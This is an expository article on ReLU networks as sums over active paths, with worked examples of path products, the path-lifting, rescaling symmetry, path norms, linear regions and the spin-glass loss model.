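# ReLU networks as sums over active paths, and path norms

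## ReLU networks, linear regions and paths

A ReLU network is a neural network whose hidden units pass positive signals unchanged and set negative ones to zero. Its output is a sum over active paths, which are the paths from an input to the output along which every hidden unit receives a positive signal. Each active path contributes its input value times the weights along it.

Learning theorists apply this picture mainly to ReLU networks. They use the products of weights to measure how rich a set of functions a network can represent, hoping to explain why trained networks do well on data they weren't trained on. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what computation a trained model carries out, apply it mainly to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They use similar sums to trace a behaviour back to a small part of the model, called a circuit.

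### Units, gates and linear regions

A feedforward network is a directed graph without cycles. Its nodes are units and each of its edges has a weight. The input units hold the coordinates of the input x. Every hidden unit v multiplies the output of each unit u that feeds it by the weight on the connecting edge, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function σ, the activation function:

o(v) = σ( Σ w(u→v) · o(u) ), with the sum over all u that feed v.

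Output units return the sum without applying σ. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, define networks this way. The layered network, in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next, is a special case. Most networks also add a constant, the bias, to each unit's sum. To avoid treating biases separately, Verbockhaven (2026), in *Rank and computation of the pathlifting Jacobian of a DAG ReLU network*, adds an input whose value is always 1 and counts each bias as the weight on an edge from it. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) instead lets paths start at hidden units, and the network computes the same function either way.

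The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is the activation function max(0, z). It can be written as z times a switch that is 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, call this switch a gate. (Authors disagree about whether the gate is 0 or 1 at z = 0, but the product is zero either way.) The term also applies to other nonlinearities, where a gate is any factor that multiplies a signal as it passes. For smooth activation functions and the attention weights of a transformer, this factor is a real number, not necessarily 0 or 1.

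Feed an input to the network and write down which hidden units are on and which are off. That list is the activation pattern of the input. As long as the pattern stays the same, every ReLU amounts to multiplication by a constant, so the whole network computes an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant. A linear region is a connected set of inputs that share a pattern. Take a network with one input and two hidden units:

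f(x) = max(0, x + 1) − 2·max(0, x).

| Inputs | First unit | Second unit | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ −1 | off | off | 0 |
| −1 < x ≤ 0 | on | off | x + 1 |
| x > 0 | on | on | 1 − x |

The graph is flat, then climbs to a height of 1 at x = 0, and then falls without end. It is continuous, with corners exactly where a unit switches. Two units could have four on/off patterns, but only three occur here. The fourth, with the first unit off and the second on, would require x to be both at most −1 and positive. Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, cite impossible patterns like this as part of the reason the number of regions does not simply double with each added unit.

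With more than one input, the regions are convex polytopes, which have flat sides and may extend to infinity. For a fixed activation pattern, each unit's on-or-off condition is a linear inequality in x, and the region is the set of inputs that satisfy all of these inequalities. A network of practical size has too many regions to list. According to earlier experiments that Sattelberg and colleagues summarize, the number of regions in a trained network grows roughly as the number of ReLUs raised to the power of the input dimension, which is often a thousand or more in image recognition.

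### Paths and path products

A path is a chain of connected units that starts at an input (or a bias) and ends at an output. Its path product is the product of the weights along it. In the small network above, the path from x through the second hidden unit has path product 1 · (−2) = −2, and the path from the first unit's bias has path product 1 · 1 = 1.

Path products depend only on the weights. The input determines which paths are active, and a path is active when all its hidden units are on. At x = −0.5, the path through the second unit still has the product −2, but it contributes nothing to the output because that unit is off. Lakshminarayanan and Singh put the path products in one vector and the input values, multiplied by the gates, in another. The output is the inner product of the two vectors.

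The vector of all path products in a network with weights θ is now usually called the path-lifting, written Φ(θ). Lakshminarayanan and Singh call it the neural path value, and Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro call it the path vector in *Path-SGD* (2015).

Φ(θ) is an enormous vector. In a layered network without biases, the number of paths is the number of inputs times the width of every hidden layer times the number of outputs. In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units each on MNIST, a dataset of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits in ten classes. Such a network has about 2.8 million weights and 7.8 trillion paths. The weights determine all the path products, so the products are very far from independent. Verbockhaven remarks that practitioners rarely handle Φ(θ) itself and compute only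 some of its attributes, such as its norm, for which there are shortcuts.

### The rescaling symmetry

The smallest ReLU network, v·max(0, ux), has a single hidden unit with incoming weight u and outgoing weight v. Doubling u and halving v leaves the function unchanged, because the hidden unit's output doubles and the halved outgoing weight cancels the increase. For example, the network outputs 6 at x = 1 and 0 at x = −1 both when u = 3 and v = 2 and when u = 6 and v = 1.

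The ReLU function is positively homogeneous, meaning that max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z) for every positive c. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c therefore leaves the function computed by a ReLU network of any size unchanged, which is called the rescaling symmetry. The factor c must be positive because a negative one would switch the unit on for the inputs that used to switch it off. Each hidden unit has its own c, so a network with a thousand hidden units has a thousand independent ways to change its weights without changing what it computes.

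Glorot and colleagues had already described a layer-by-layer version of the symmetry in 2011, and listed it among the potential problems of rectifier networks. It is a problem for anyone who wants to infer something about a network from the size of its weights. Weight decay, a common training penalty, keeps the sum of squared weights small. That sum is 13 for the pair (3, 2), 37 for the pair (6, 1), and just over nine million for u = 3,000 and v = 0.002, although all three pairs compute the same function. The path product is 6 for all three. Rescaling a unit never changes a path product, because a path through that unit enters on an edge multiplied by c and leaves on an edge divided by c.

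Gradient descent is also sensitive to the choice of scale. Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro give an example in which two networks compute the same function before a gradient step and very different functions after it.

### Why theorists want something better than counting weights

Training reduces a network's loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are, on the training data, but the network also needs a low loss on new data to be useful. The generalization error is the gap between the average loss on new data and the average loss on the training data. Theorists try to bound this gap using the capacity, or richness, of the set of functions that training chooses from. The richer the set, the easier it is to find a function that fits the training data by coincidence. A typical bound grows like √(C/m), where C measures capacity and m is the number of training examples.

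The oldest choice for C is, in effect, the number of weights. For networks of hard-threshold units, whose output jumps between two values, the VC dimension (the largest number of points that the network can label in every possible way) equals the number of weights up to logarithmic factors. The digit network of Glorot and colleagues had 2,800,000 weights and 50,000 training images, so the bound, ignoring constants, is √(2,800,000 / 50,000), or about 7.5. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound gives no information about the trained network's error, which was 1.43% on the test images.

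So something other than the number of weights limits the capacity of such networks. The norm of the weights is a candidate, because in linear prediction the capacity depends on the norm of the weight vector, with little or no dependence on the number of coordinates. The bounds hold even in infinitely many dimensions, provided the data are bounded. In their paper on capacity control, Neyshabur and colleagues asked whether a norm of the weights can also bound the capacity of a deep network, however large the network is.

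The rescaling symmetry means that the norm must be chosen carefully. If a measure is 13 for one set of weights and nine million for another that computes the same function, it depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scaling. A path norm, which is a norm of the path-lifting, is unchanged by rescaling. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro also offer a more intuitive motivation, which is that a unit's incoming weights hardly matter if no path with large weights leads out of it. For example, a unit with an incoming weight of one million and outgoing weights of zero adds a trillion to the sum of squares, but every path product through it is zero. The unit has no effect on the output and adds nothing to the path norm.

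Path products can also give Lipschitz bounds, the usual tool for analyzing stability. A Lipschitz bound limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the input or in the weights. For example, v·max(0, ux) changes by at most |uv|, the absolute path product, per unit of change in x.

### Transformers

A transformer language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector. This vector is the first term of a running sum at the token's position, called the residual stream, and every later block adds its output to that sum. Attention blocks alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. An attention block moves information between positions. For each reading position, it computes non-negative attention weights that add up to 1 and set how much that position reads from each other position. An MLP block is a small feedforward network that acts on each position separately.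 A final linear map converts the residual stream into scores for the possible next tokens.

### Where the path view came from

In 2011, Glorot and colleagues attributed the only nonlinearity of a rectifier network to "path selection". The input selects a set of active units, and the computation on that set is linear. In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) used an explicit sum over paths to study why training so rarely gets stuck in a bad local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves but that is much worse than the best one. They wrote the output as a sum over paths, each with a 0-or-1 variable for whether it is active. They then treated these variables as random, assumed that every path is equally likely to be active, and gave each path an independent input. With some further assumptions, the loss has the same form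 as the energy of a spin glass, a physicist's model of a disordered magnet. The low-lying minima of this energy are in a narrow band just above the global minimum. Choromanska and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may be unrealistic.

Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, started from the same path sum, dropped most of the assumptions and reached the stronger conclusion that, for squared loss, every local minimum is global. The proof still assumes that all paths are active with the same probability ρ, and that whether a path is active is independent of the input and the weights. Under these assumptions, averaging over the random gates replaces every 0 or 1 with ρ, which leaves a linear network times a constant. Real ReLU networks are interesting because their gates depend on the input, so the theorem is much better evidence about deep linear networks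 than about ReLU networks. The path sum itself holds without any of these assumptions.

The line of work on capacity began in 2015, when Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro proposed the path regularizer, a penalty on the size of the path products. *Path-SGD* turned it into a training method the same year, and Neyshabur's doctoral thesis, *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017), uses the name "Path-norm". The definitions applied only to fairly simple networks until *A Path-Norm Toolkit for Modern Networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) extended them to networks that combine biases, pooling and skip connections (edges that jump over layers). This made it possible to compute the resulting bounds for standard image classifiers. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) uses the path-lifting to choose among rescaled versions of the same network.

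Interpretability researchers came to path sums through transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced path expansion, which multiplies out a transformer's layers into a sum of end-to-end terms. They worked with small models that have attention blocks but no MLP blocks, and said they had had much less success in understanding MLPs. Gonon and colleagues' framework handles ReLUs, pooling and skip connections but not attention, which a full transformer also needs.

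## Writing a network's output as a sum over active paths

The path sum comes from writing each ReLU as multiplication by a gate, substituting each layer into the next, and multiplying out the brackets. A network with two hidden layers and no biases is enough to show every step.

### Substituting and multiplying out

If a unit receives the weighted sum z and g is its gate, then ReLU(z) = g · z. Write k for an input, a for a unit in the first hidden layer, b for a unit in the second, and y for the output. The layers compute

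o(a) = g(a) · Σ w(k→a) · x(k), with the sum over all inputs k,

o(b) = g(b) · Σ w(a→b) · o(a), with the sum over all first-layer units a,

y = Σ w(b→y) · o(b), with the sum over all second-layer units b.

Now put the formula for o(a) into the formula for o(b), and the result into the formula for y. At any particular input every gate is just a number, so the brackets multiply out in the usual way:

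y = Σ x(k) · [w(k→a) · w(a→b) · w(b→y)] · [g(a) · g(b)], with the sum over all k, a and b.

Each choice of k, a and b is one path from an input to the output. The bracket of weights is its path product. The bracket of gates is 1 if both hidden units are on, and 0 if either is off. A third hidden layer would add one more weight, one more gate and one more index to sum over. So for any depth

f(x) = Σ (input coordinate) × (path product) × (product of gates), with the sum over all paths.

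Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, write out this expansion in full and without approximation for any number of layers.

### A worked example

Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two units each:

a1 = ReLU(2x1 − x2), a2 = ReLU(x1 + x2),

b1 = ReLU(a1 − a2), b2 = ReLU(a1 + 2a2),

y = 3b1 − b2.

The network has 2 · 2 · 2 = 8 paths. The path from x1 through a1 and b1 has weights 2, 1 and 3, so its path product is 6. The table lists each path's product and its contribution at the inputs (3, 1) and (1, 1).

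| Path | Path product | Term at (3, 1) | Term at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 → a1 → b1 → y | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| x1 → a1 → b2 → y | −2 | −6 | −2 |
| x1 → a2 → b1 → y | −3 | −9 | 0 |
| x1 → a2 → b2 → y | −2 | −6 | −2 |
| x2 → a1 → b1 → y | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| x2 → a1 → b2 → y | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 → a2 → b1 → y | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| x2 → a2 → b2 → y | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Sum | | −10 | −5 |

Computing the output layer by layer gives the same answers. At (3, 1), the first layer is a1 = 5 and a2 = 4, the second is b1 = 1 and b2 = 13, and y = 3 − 13 = −10. Every hidden unit is on, so all eight paths are active. The weight products of the four paths from x1 add up to −1 and those of the four paths from x2 add up to −7, so near this input the network is the linear function y = −x1 − 7x2.

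At (1, 1) the first layer outputs a1 = 1 and a2 = 2. Unit b1 receives 1 − 2 = −1 and switches off, while b2 = 5, so y = −5. The four paths through b1 drop out. The products of the remaining paths add up to −4 from x1 and −1 from x2, so the network now computes y = −4x1 − x2 with the same weights as before.

### The matrix form

The same calculation is shorter in matrices. Put the weights into each layer in a matrix W, with one row per receiving unit, and put the gates of each hidden layer on the diagonal of a matrix D(x) that is zero everywhere else. Multiplying by D(x) keeps the values of the units that are on and erases the others. For two hidden layers,

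f(x) = W₃ D₂(x) W₂ D₁(x) W₁ x,

and deeper networks continue the alternation.

In the example, W₁ has rows (2, −1) and (1, 1), W₂ has rows (1, −1) and (1, 2), and W₃ is the single row (3, −1). Both first-layer units are on at both inputs, so D₁ is the identity. The product W₂W₁ has rows (1, −2) and (4, 1), which are the slopes of the sums entering b1 and b2. With b1 and b2 both on, the output has slopes 3 · (1, −2) − (4, 1) = (−1, −7). With only b2 on, the output has slopes −(4, 1) = (−4, −1).

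Mestre, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *GLAI*, start from the matrix form and obtain the path sum by expanding the product entry by entry. They call the matrix identity "clearly not a novelty", though in their view few authors state it explicitly. (Their own interest is practical: they fix a network's gates partway through training and retrain only the rest.)

The matrix form also gives an efficient way to compute the sum. Each matrix product adds up the contributions of all paths reaching a unit before going on to the next layer, so paths that begin alike share their early multiplications. A network with 100 inputs, ten hidden layers of 100 units and one output has 10²² paths but only about 100,000 weights, and one pass through the network uses each weight once.

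### The gradient at an input

Inside a linear region the gates do not change, so each active path contributes its starting coordinate times a constant. The derivative of the output with respect to an input coordinate is the sum of the path products of the active paths that start at that coordinate. In the example, the gradient is (−1, −7) at (3, 1) and (−4, −1) at (1, 1). Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing derivatives in neural networks, computes these sums in one backward pass without listing the paths.

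In a network without biases, the output also equals the dot product of the gradient and the input, f(x) = ∇f(x) · x. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) prove this in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* using the way the network scales. Multiplying the input by a positive number c multiplies every hidden value by c and leaves the gates unchanged, so f(cx) = c · f(x). For instance, doubling the input from (3, 1) to (6, 2) doubles the output from −10 to −20.

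The formula for the output holds at every input, but the formula for the gradient holds only where no hidden unit's input is zero. At (2, 1), units a1 and a2 both equal 3, and the input to b1 is zero. If b1 counts as off, the slopes are (−4, −1) and the output is −8 − 1 = −9. If it counts as on, the slopes are (−1, −7) and the output is −2 − 7 = −9. The output is the same either way, but the slopes differ, so the graph has a crease at (2, 1) and the gradient is undefined there.

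The path sum can give the wrong slope even where the function is smooth. The network max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. At x = 0 both units receive zero. If both gates count as 0 there, no path is active and the sum of active path products is 0 instead of 1. Such inputs are exceptional because they lie on the boundaries between activation patterns.

### Biases

A bias enters the network at a hidden or output unit, so its paths start there. The path product is the bias times the weights from that unit to the output, and the path is active only if every hidden unit on it is active, including any hidden unit it starts at. In the example, a bias on b1 would start one path, and a bias on a1 would start two, one through b1 and one through b2.

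If we give b1 a bias of 2, it receives 1 − 2 + 2 = 1 at (1, 1) and switches on. All eight input paths are now active and contribute −1 − 7 = −8, while the bias path contributes 2 · 3 = 6, for a total of −2. Calculating the output directly also gives 3 · 1 − 5 = −2. The bias adds its own term to the sum and also activates the four input paths through b1.

Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability*, include bias paths in the path-lifting. Earlier path regularizers, such as the one in Path-SGD, left these paths out. Their matrix form is the alternating product for the input plus one term per layer, in which that layer's bias vector is multiplied by the gates and weights that come after it. Mestre and colleagues avoid the extra terms by carrying a constant input of 1 through every layer, so that each bias becomes an ordinary weight.

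Biases also mean that the input gradient no longer accounts for the whole output. Srinivas and Fleuret show that

f(x) = ∇ₓf · x + ∇ᵦf · b,

where b lists all the biases and ∇ᵦf is the gradient with respect to them. Each entry of ∇ᵦf is a sum over active paths from the unit with that bias to the output. Their example is f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). At x = 2 the hidden unit is off, the slope is zero and the output is 1, all of which comes from the output bias.

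This matters for saliency maps, which explain a network's decision by giving each input coordinate a score. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no saliency map can, for every piecewise-linear function, both determine the output at a given input and stay constant throughout each linear region. This is because an affine function of D inputs has D slopes and an intercept, while a saliency map has only D scores. They therefore score the biases as well. In practical networks, they found that implicit biases, such as the running averages in batch normalization (a step that recentres and rescales a layer's signals), were often much larger than the explicit ones.

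### Skip connections and pooling

Many networks aren't simple stacks of layers, so substituting layer by layer doesn't always work. Gonon and colleagues go unit by unit instead, in an order in which every unit comes after the units that feed it. They first show that the output of every non-input unit v has the form

o(v) = g(v) · bias(v) + Σ g(u→v) · w(u→v) · o(u), with the sum over all u that feed v,

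where g(u→v) is a gate on the edge from u to v. For a ReLU unit, all the incoming edges share the unit's own gate.

The rest of the proof is by induction over the units in order. A path ending at v is either v alone, which stands for its bias, or a path ending at some u that feeds v, extended by the edge u→v. Extending a path multiplies its path product by w(u→v) and its activity by g(u→v). So if the path sum is correct for every u that feeds v, it is correct for v. It is trivially correct for the inputs, so it is correct for every later unit, including the outputs.

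The proof covers skip connections unchanged, because a skip connection is just another edge. In *residual networks*, which add a block's input to its output, the skip edge has weight 1 and leaves the path product unchanged. Adding a skip edge of weight 1 from a1 directly to y in the example would create two new paths, with products 2 and −1. At (1, 1), they would add 2 − 1 = 1, the value of a1, to the output, raising it from −5 to −4.

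Average pooling, which replaces a group of K values with their mean, is a unit with weights 1/K and a gate that is always 1. A trained batch normalization layer multiplies each input by a constant and adds another constant, so it too consists of units without a ReLU. A convolutional layer is an ordinary layer in which many edges carry the same weight.

Max pooling keeps the largest of a group of values, and the edges have gates to handle this case. Only the edge from the largest value gets a gate of 1, so a path through the pooling unit is active only if it enters along that edge. Let m = max(a1, a2) in the example. At (3, 1), a1 = 5 and a2 = 4, so m is the sum over paths through a1, 2 · 3 − 1 · 1 = 5. At (1, 1), a1 = 1 and a2 = 2, so m is the sum over paths through a2, 1 + 1 = 2. In a tie, Gonon and colleagues set the gate to 1 only for the input that comes first in a fixed order, because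 setting both gates to 1 would count the value twice. Their rule also covers pooling units that output the k-th largest value.

The sum over paths also works when the gates take values other than 0 and 1. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) gives each unit a slope of either 1 or a constant α set for its layer, and multiplies the slopes along each path. Setting α = 0 gives the ordinary ReLU, while a small positive α gives the *leaky* ReLU, which lets through a small fraction of a negative input. With the leaky ReLU, no path is completely inactive. For example, if three units on a path have negative inputs and their layers use α = 0.01, the path's contribution is multiplied by one millionth.

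### The path-lifting and the path-activation matrix

Gonon and colleagues collect all this in one line. For a network with a single output,

f(x) = ⟨Φ(θ), A(θ, x) (x, 1)⟩.

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, Φ(θ) is the path-lifting, and (x, 1) is the input with an extra coordinate equal to 1. A(θ, x) is the path-activation matrix, with one row per path, one column per input coordinate, and a last column for the biases. The entry for a path and an input coordinate is 1 if the path is active and starts at that coordinate, and 0 otherwise. An active path that starts at a bias has its 1 in the last column. With several outputs, the formula applies to each output separately, using the paths that end at that output.

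With the paths in the order of the table, the example has

Φ(θ) = (6, −2, −3, −2, −3, 1, −3, −2).

At the input (3, 1), the matrix turns (3, 1, 1) into (3, 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1), whose inner product with Φ(θ) is −10. At (1, 1), it turns (1, 1, 1) into (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1), whose inner product with Φ(θ) is −5.

The input enters only through (x, 1) and through A(θ, x), which also depends on the weights. The matrix A has only finitely many possible values, so as the input or the weights vary, it stays constant until some unit switches on or off. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* notes that rescaling a hidden unit changes neither Φ nor A.

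As long as the gates don't change, the output is linear in Φ(θ), so the effect of changing a weight is easy to work out. Suppose the example's a1-to-b1 weight doubles from 1 to 2. At (3, 1), the two paths through this edge originally contributed 18 and −3. Both contributions double, so the output should rise by 15 to 5. Computing it directly gives the same result, since b1 becomes 10 − 4 = 6 and y = 18 − 13 = 5.

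The path-lifting Φ(θ) alone does not determine the function, however. The networks 2·max(0, 3x) and −2·max(0, −3x) both have the single path product 6, but for positive x the first outputs 6x and the second outputs 0, because its hidden unit is off. Adding the signs of the weights to Φ(θ) is enough to determine the function. Stock and Gribonval called Φ an embedding. Gonon and colleagues renamed it the path-lifting because "embedding" wrongly suggests that different networks always have different images.

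### What a fixed activation pattern allows

Alexandr and Montúfar (2025), in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*, ask which outputs are possible when the activation pattern is fixed and the weights may take any values. Without biases, the network multiplies each input with this pattern by a matrix M. The entry of M for a given input unit and output unit is the sum of the path products of the active paths that join them. Each entry is a polynomial in the weights, with no weight raised to a power above 1.

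Units that are off have no influence on M, so the network might as well be a linear network made up of the active units alone. It follows that the rank of M is at most the smallest number of active units in any hidden layer. Take two inputs, two outputs, and one hidden layer with two units, of which one is on. Every path has to go through that unit, so each entry of M is an incoming weight times an outgoing weight, and

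M₁₁ · M₂₂ = M₁₂ · M₂₁.

No choice of weights makes the network copy its input on this region, because copying would need M₁₁ = M₂₂ = 1 and M₁₂ = M₂₁ = 0. The constraint also limits which data the network can fit. The network can produce any output at a single data point, but its outputs at two linearly independent points in the region must satisfy the same kind of equation.

The matrices of different regions also constrain each other, because the regions share weights. With one hidden layer and no biases, M is a sum with one term for each active unit, and each term is the unit's column of outgoing weights times its row of incoming weights. When one unit switches on, M changes by that unit's term, which has rank at most 1 and is the same wherever in input space the switch happens. Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*, prove that these facts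 generate every polynomial relation among the matrices of the different regions, provided no unit's incoming weights are all zero and no two units have proportional incoming weights. With n₀ inputs, n₁ hidden units and n₂ outputs, the set of matrices that satisfy the relations has dimension n₁(n₀ + n₂ − 1), which is the number of weights minus one for each hidden unit. Verbockhaven finds the same number of independent directions in which the path products can move.

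These equations are necessary but not sufficient. They apply to a fixed list of patterns and leave out the inequalities that the weights must satisfy for those patterns to occur. The result of Finkel and colleagues covers only networks with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, Alexandr and Montúfar give some of the relations but not a complete list.

Fixing the activation pattern is also useful in proofs about exact computation. *The Complexity of ReLU Network Synthesis from a Parameter Multiset* (2026) uses the path sums to bound the coefficients of each affine function, and compares two networks one activation pattern at a time.

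### What the identity leaves unexplained

An exact formula with 10²² terms explains little. Each added layer multiplies the number of paths by its width, and excluding paths through inactive units still leaves a very large number. If half the units are inactive in each of ten layers of 100 units, each input coordinate still has 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, active paths to the output.

The individual terms can also be misleading. In the example, the largest term at (3, 1) is +18, although the output is −10. The four paths through b1 contribute 18, −9, −3 and −3, which sum to only 3. The same problem arises when Lim and colleagues use paths to explain classifications. In one of their small examples, the input (1, 4) produces an output of 3, which puts it in the positive class. One path contributes 3, another contributes −1, and biases elsewhere add 1. They explain the decision by the path that contributes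 3, because it agrees with the class the network chose. That explanation may well be easier to read, but nothing in the path sum justifies leaving out the other path, which is just as active.

The more serious gap is that the derivation treats the gates as known numbers, when the only way to find them is to run the network. The gate of b1, for example, depends on every weight below it. Suppose we remove the edge from a1 to b1 in the example and want the new output at (3, 1). Deleting the two paths that use the edge removes the terms 18 and −3, and the remaining six terms add up to −25. The real output is −13, because without the edge b1 receives −4 and switches off, which deactivates two more paths that never used the edge. Gates can also change when the input moves. The slopes at (3, 1) predict an output of −1 − 7 = −8 at (1, 1), but the network outputs −5.

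Much of what a network learns appears to be in its gates. Lakshminarayanan and Singh separated the gates from the path products by using two networks of the same shape, one to supply the gates and one to supply the weights that multiply the signal. They took gates from different stages of ordinary training, held them fixed, and trained the other network's weights from a random start. With gates from early in training, the result generalized worse than a standard kernel method based on infinitely wide networks. With gates from late in training, it beat the kernel method and did as well as an ordinary ReLU network. They conclude that almost all the information the network learns is stored in the gates. The experiment supports a slightly weaker claim, since the second network still had to learn its weights from the data. But it does show that, given good gates, training could find new path products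 that worked as well as the original ones.

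## How the set of active paths changes with the input

The four hidden units of the running example could be on or off in 16 combinations. Leaving aside inputs exactly on a border, only five of them occur:

| Inputs | Units on | Active paths | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −x1 < x2 < x1/2 | a1, a2, b1, b2 | 8 | −x1 − 7x2 |
| x1/2 < x2 < 2x1 | a1, a2, b2 | 4 | −4x1 − x2 |
| x2 < 2x1 and x2 < −x1 | a1, b1, b2 | 4 | 4x1 − 2x2 |
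| x2 > 2x1 and x2 > −x1 | a2, b2 | 2 | −2x1 − 2x2 |
| 2x1 < x2 < −x1 | none | 0 | 0 |

The regions are five wedges that meet at the origin. The inputs (3, 1) and (1, 1) lie in the first two, on either side of the line x1 = 2x2.

### Crossing a border

With a1 and a2 on, b1 receives a1 − a2 = x1 − 2x2, so it switches off at the line x1 = 2x2, which deactivates four paths. Just before that, at inputs close to (2, 1), those paths contribute about 12, −6, −3 and −3. These contributions cancel, so the output is −9 on both sides of the line even though half the paths are no longer active.

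The same cancellation happens in a network of any depth. Together, the active paths through a hidden unit contribute the unit's input times the sum of the active path products from that unit to the output. When the unit switches, its input is zero, so these paths' contributions sum to zero.

The four paths through b1 contribute 3(x1 − 2x2) in total, so the slopes jump by (−3, 6) when these paths become inactive. This change is at right angles to the border. The two formulas agree everywhere along the border. For example, both give −9 at (2, 1) and −18 at (4, 2).

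Paths switch in groups because they share units. In the digit network of Glorot and colleagues, with three hidden layers of 1,000 units, each hidden unit lies on 7.8 billion of the 7.8 trillion paths. When a unit switches on or off, so does every path through it whose other units are all on. One unit's switching can also make other units switch. At the border between the third wedge and the last, a1 switches off while a2 is already off, so b1 and b2 output zero too. This simultaneous switching is typical of networks without biases. With generic biases, crossing a border usually switches only one unit.

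If every route from a unit to the output passes through another unit that is off, no path through the first unit is active, whether that unit is on or off. Switching it therefore does not change the set of active paths or create a crease in the function.

### How many regions trained networks have

Five patterns out of 16 is a mild reduction compared with that in larger networks. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2025) summarizes the theory. The maximum number of regions grows polynomially with the width and exponentially with the depth and the input dimension, but typically only a small part of weight space reaches this maximum. For random weights under reasonable conditions, the expected number of regions is at most about the number of units raised to the power of the input dimension, regardless of depth.

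Exact counts are feasible when a network has only two inputs. Qi and Wei (2023), in *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions*, counted the regions of a network with three hidden layers of 32 units as it trained on random points with random labels. The untrained network had about 1,150 regions, compared with 96² = 9,216 and the 2⁹⁶ (about 8 × 10²⁸) on/off patterns of its 96 hidden units. After 50,000 passes through the data, the counts were as follows.

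| Training points | Regions after training |
|---|---|
| 200 | 2,455 |
| 500 | 4,212 |
| 1,000 | 3,138 |
| 2,000 | 1,953 |
| 5,000 | 605 |
| 10,000 | 35 |

The number of regions rises while the network can still memorize the labels and collapses when it can't. Qi and Wei attribute the collapse to data too complex for the network to fit, which is plausible because accuracy starts to fall at around 2,000 points. The experiment is small and uses artificial data, so the exact turning point is less informative than the scale of the counts, which stay below 9,216 throughout. Most of the regions contain no training data. With 200 training points, at most 200 of the 2,455 regions can contain one.

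They also counted regions along straight lines through the input space, in networks with 48, 96 and 192 hidden units. The count stayed within a constant factor of the number of hidden units throughout training.

Nobody can list the regions of an image classifier this way, so Patel and Montúfar measure how dense the borders are near the data. They add a little Gaussian noise to every bias, take the expected area of border inside a small ball around an input, divide by the ball's volume and let the ball shrink. They call the average of the result over the data the local complexity. It is approximately a sum over hidden units, in which a unit counts for more if its input is close to the switching point and changes quickly with the network's input. A unit counts only if an active path leads from it to the output, because otherwise the network's function has no crease at that unit's border.

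In one experiment, Patel and Montúfar trained a network with 200 units per layer on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, starting from weights twice the usual size. Late in training, the local complexity and the average size of the gradient both dropped, and the network became harder to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to the image. Up to correction terms, the average gradient is provably at most a constant times the local complexity. But the constant depends on how steep the later layers are, which also changes during training, and Patel and Montúfar report that the gradient and the local complexity don't always move together. Local complexity is a density, so it can show that a network's regions near the data have become sparser but not how many there are.

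### Treating active paths as random

Gates that depend on the input are awkward to analyse, which is why the spin-glass model of Choromanska and colleagues makes them random. It also gives each path its own input, although in a real network all the paths that start at one coordinate carry the same number. Two further assumptions let them replace the network's weights with a smaller set of Λ distinct values, spread evenly over the connections, and a last one fixes the sum of their squares. For a network with H layers of weights, the loss then becomes, up to constants,

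L(w) = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) · Σ X(i₁,…,i_H) · w(i₁) ⋯ w(i_H), with the sum over all choices of H weights,

where the X are independent Gaussian numbers. Physicists already knew a great deal about this function.

Under these assumptions, the critical points of a large network's loss surface, where the gradient is zero, fall into bands according to their loss. Those in the lowest band, just above the global minimum, are almost all local minima. The next band also contains saddle points where the surface curves downward in one direction, the band above that adds saddle points with two downward directions, and so on. Above a certain loss, practically every critical point has a very large number of downward directions. Gradient descent would therefore rarely get stuck there, and the minima where it does stop would all be about equally good.

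To test this, Choromanska and colleagues trained many networks with one hidden layer on digit images shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. The final test losses varied less from run to run in larger networks, much as the energies did in their spin-glass simulations. The correlation between training and test loss fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden units to 0.41 with 500, so finding the exact global minimum would gain little in large networks. These results support the conclusion about large networks, but they are weak evidence for the model of active paths, because many other mechanisms could make large networks behave alike and the experiment did not measure which paths were active.

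The model is wrong about real gates. If the eight paths of the running example switched independently, there would be 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of active paths, but only five occur. Two paths that differ only in their starting coordinate are always both active or both inactive. In the digit network, 3,000 gates determine which of the 7.8 trillion paths are active.

Assuming that path activity is independent of the input is an even bigger problem. If every path is active with probability ρ, the average output of the running example is the single linear function ρ(−x1 − 7x2) everywhere, while the actual network uses five linear functions. At (−1, −1), the average is 8ρ, but the actual network outputs 0 because all its hidden units are off.

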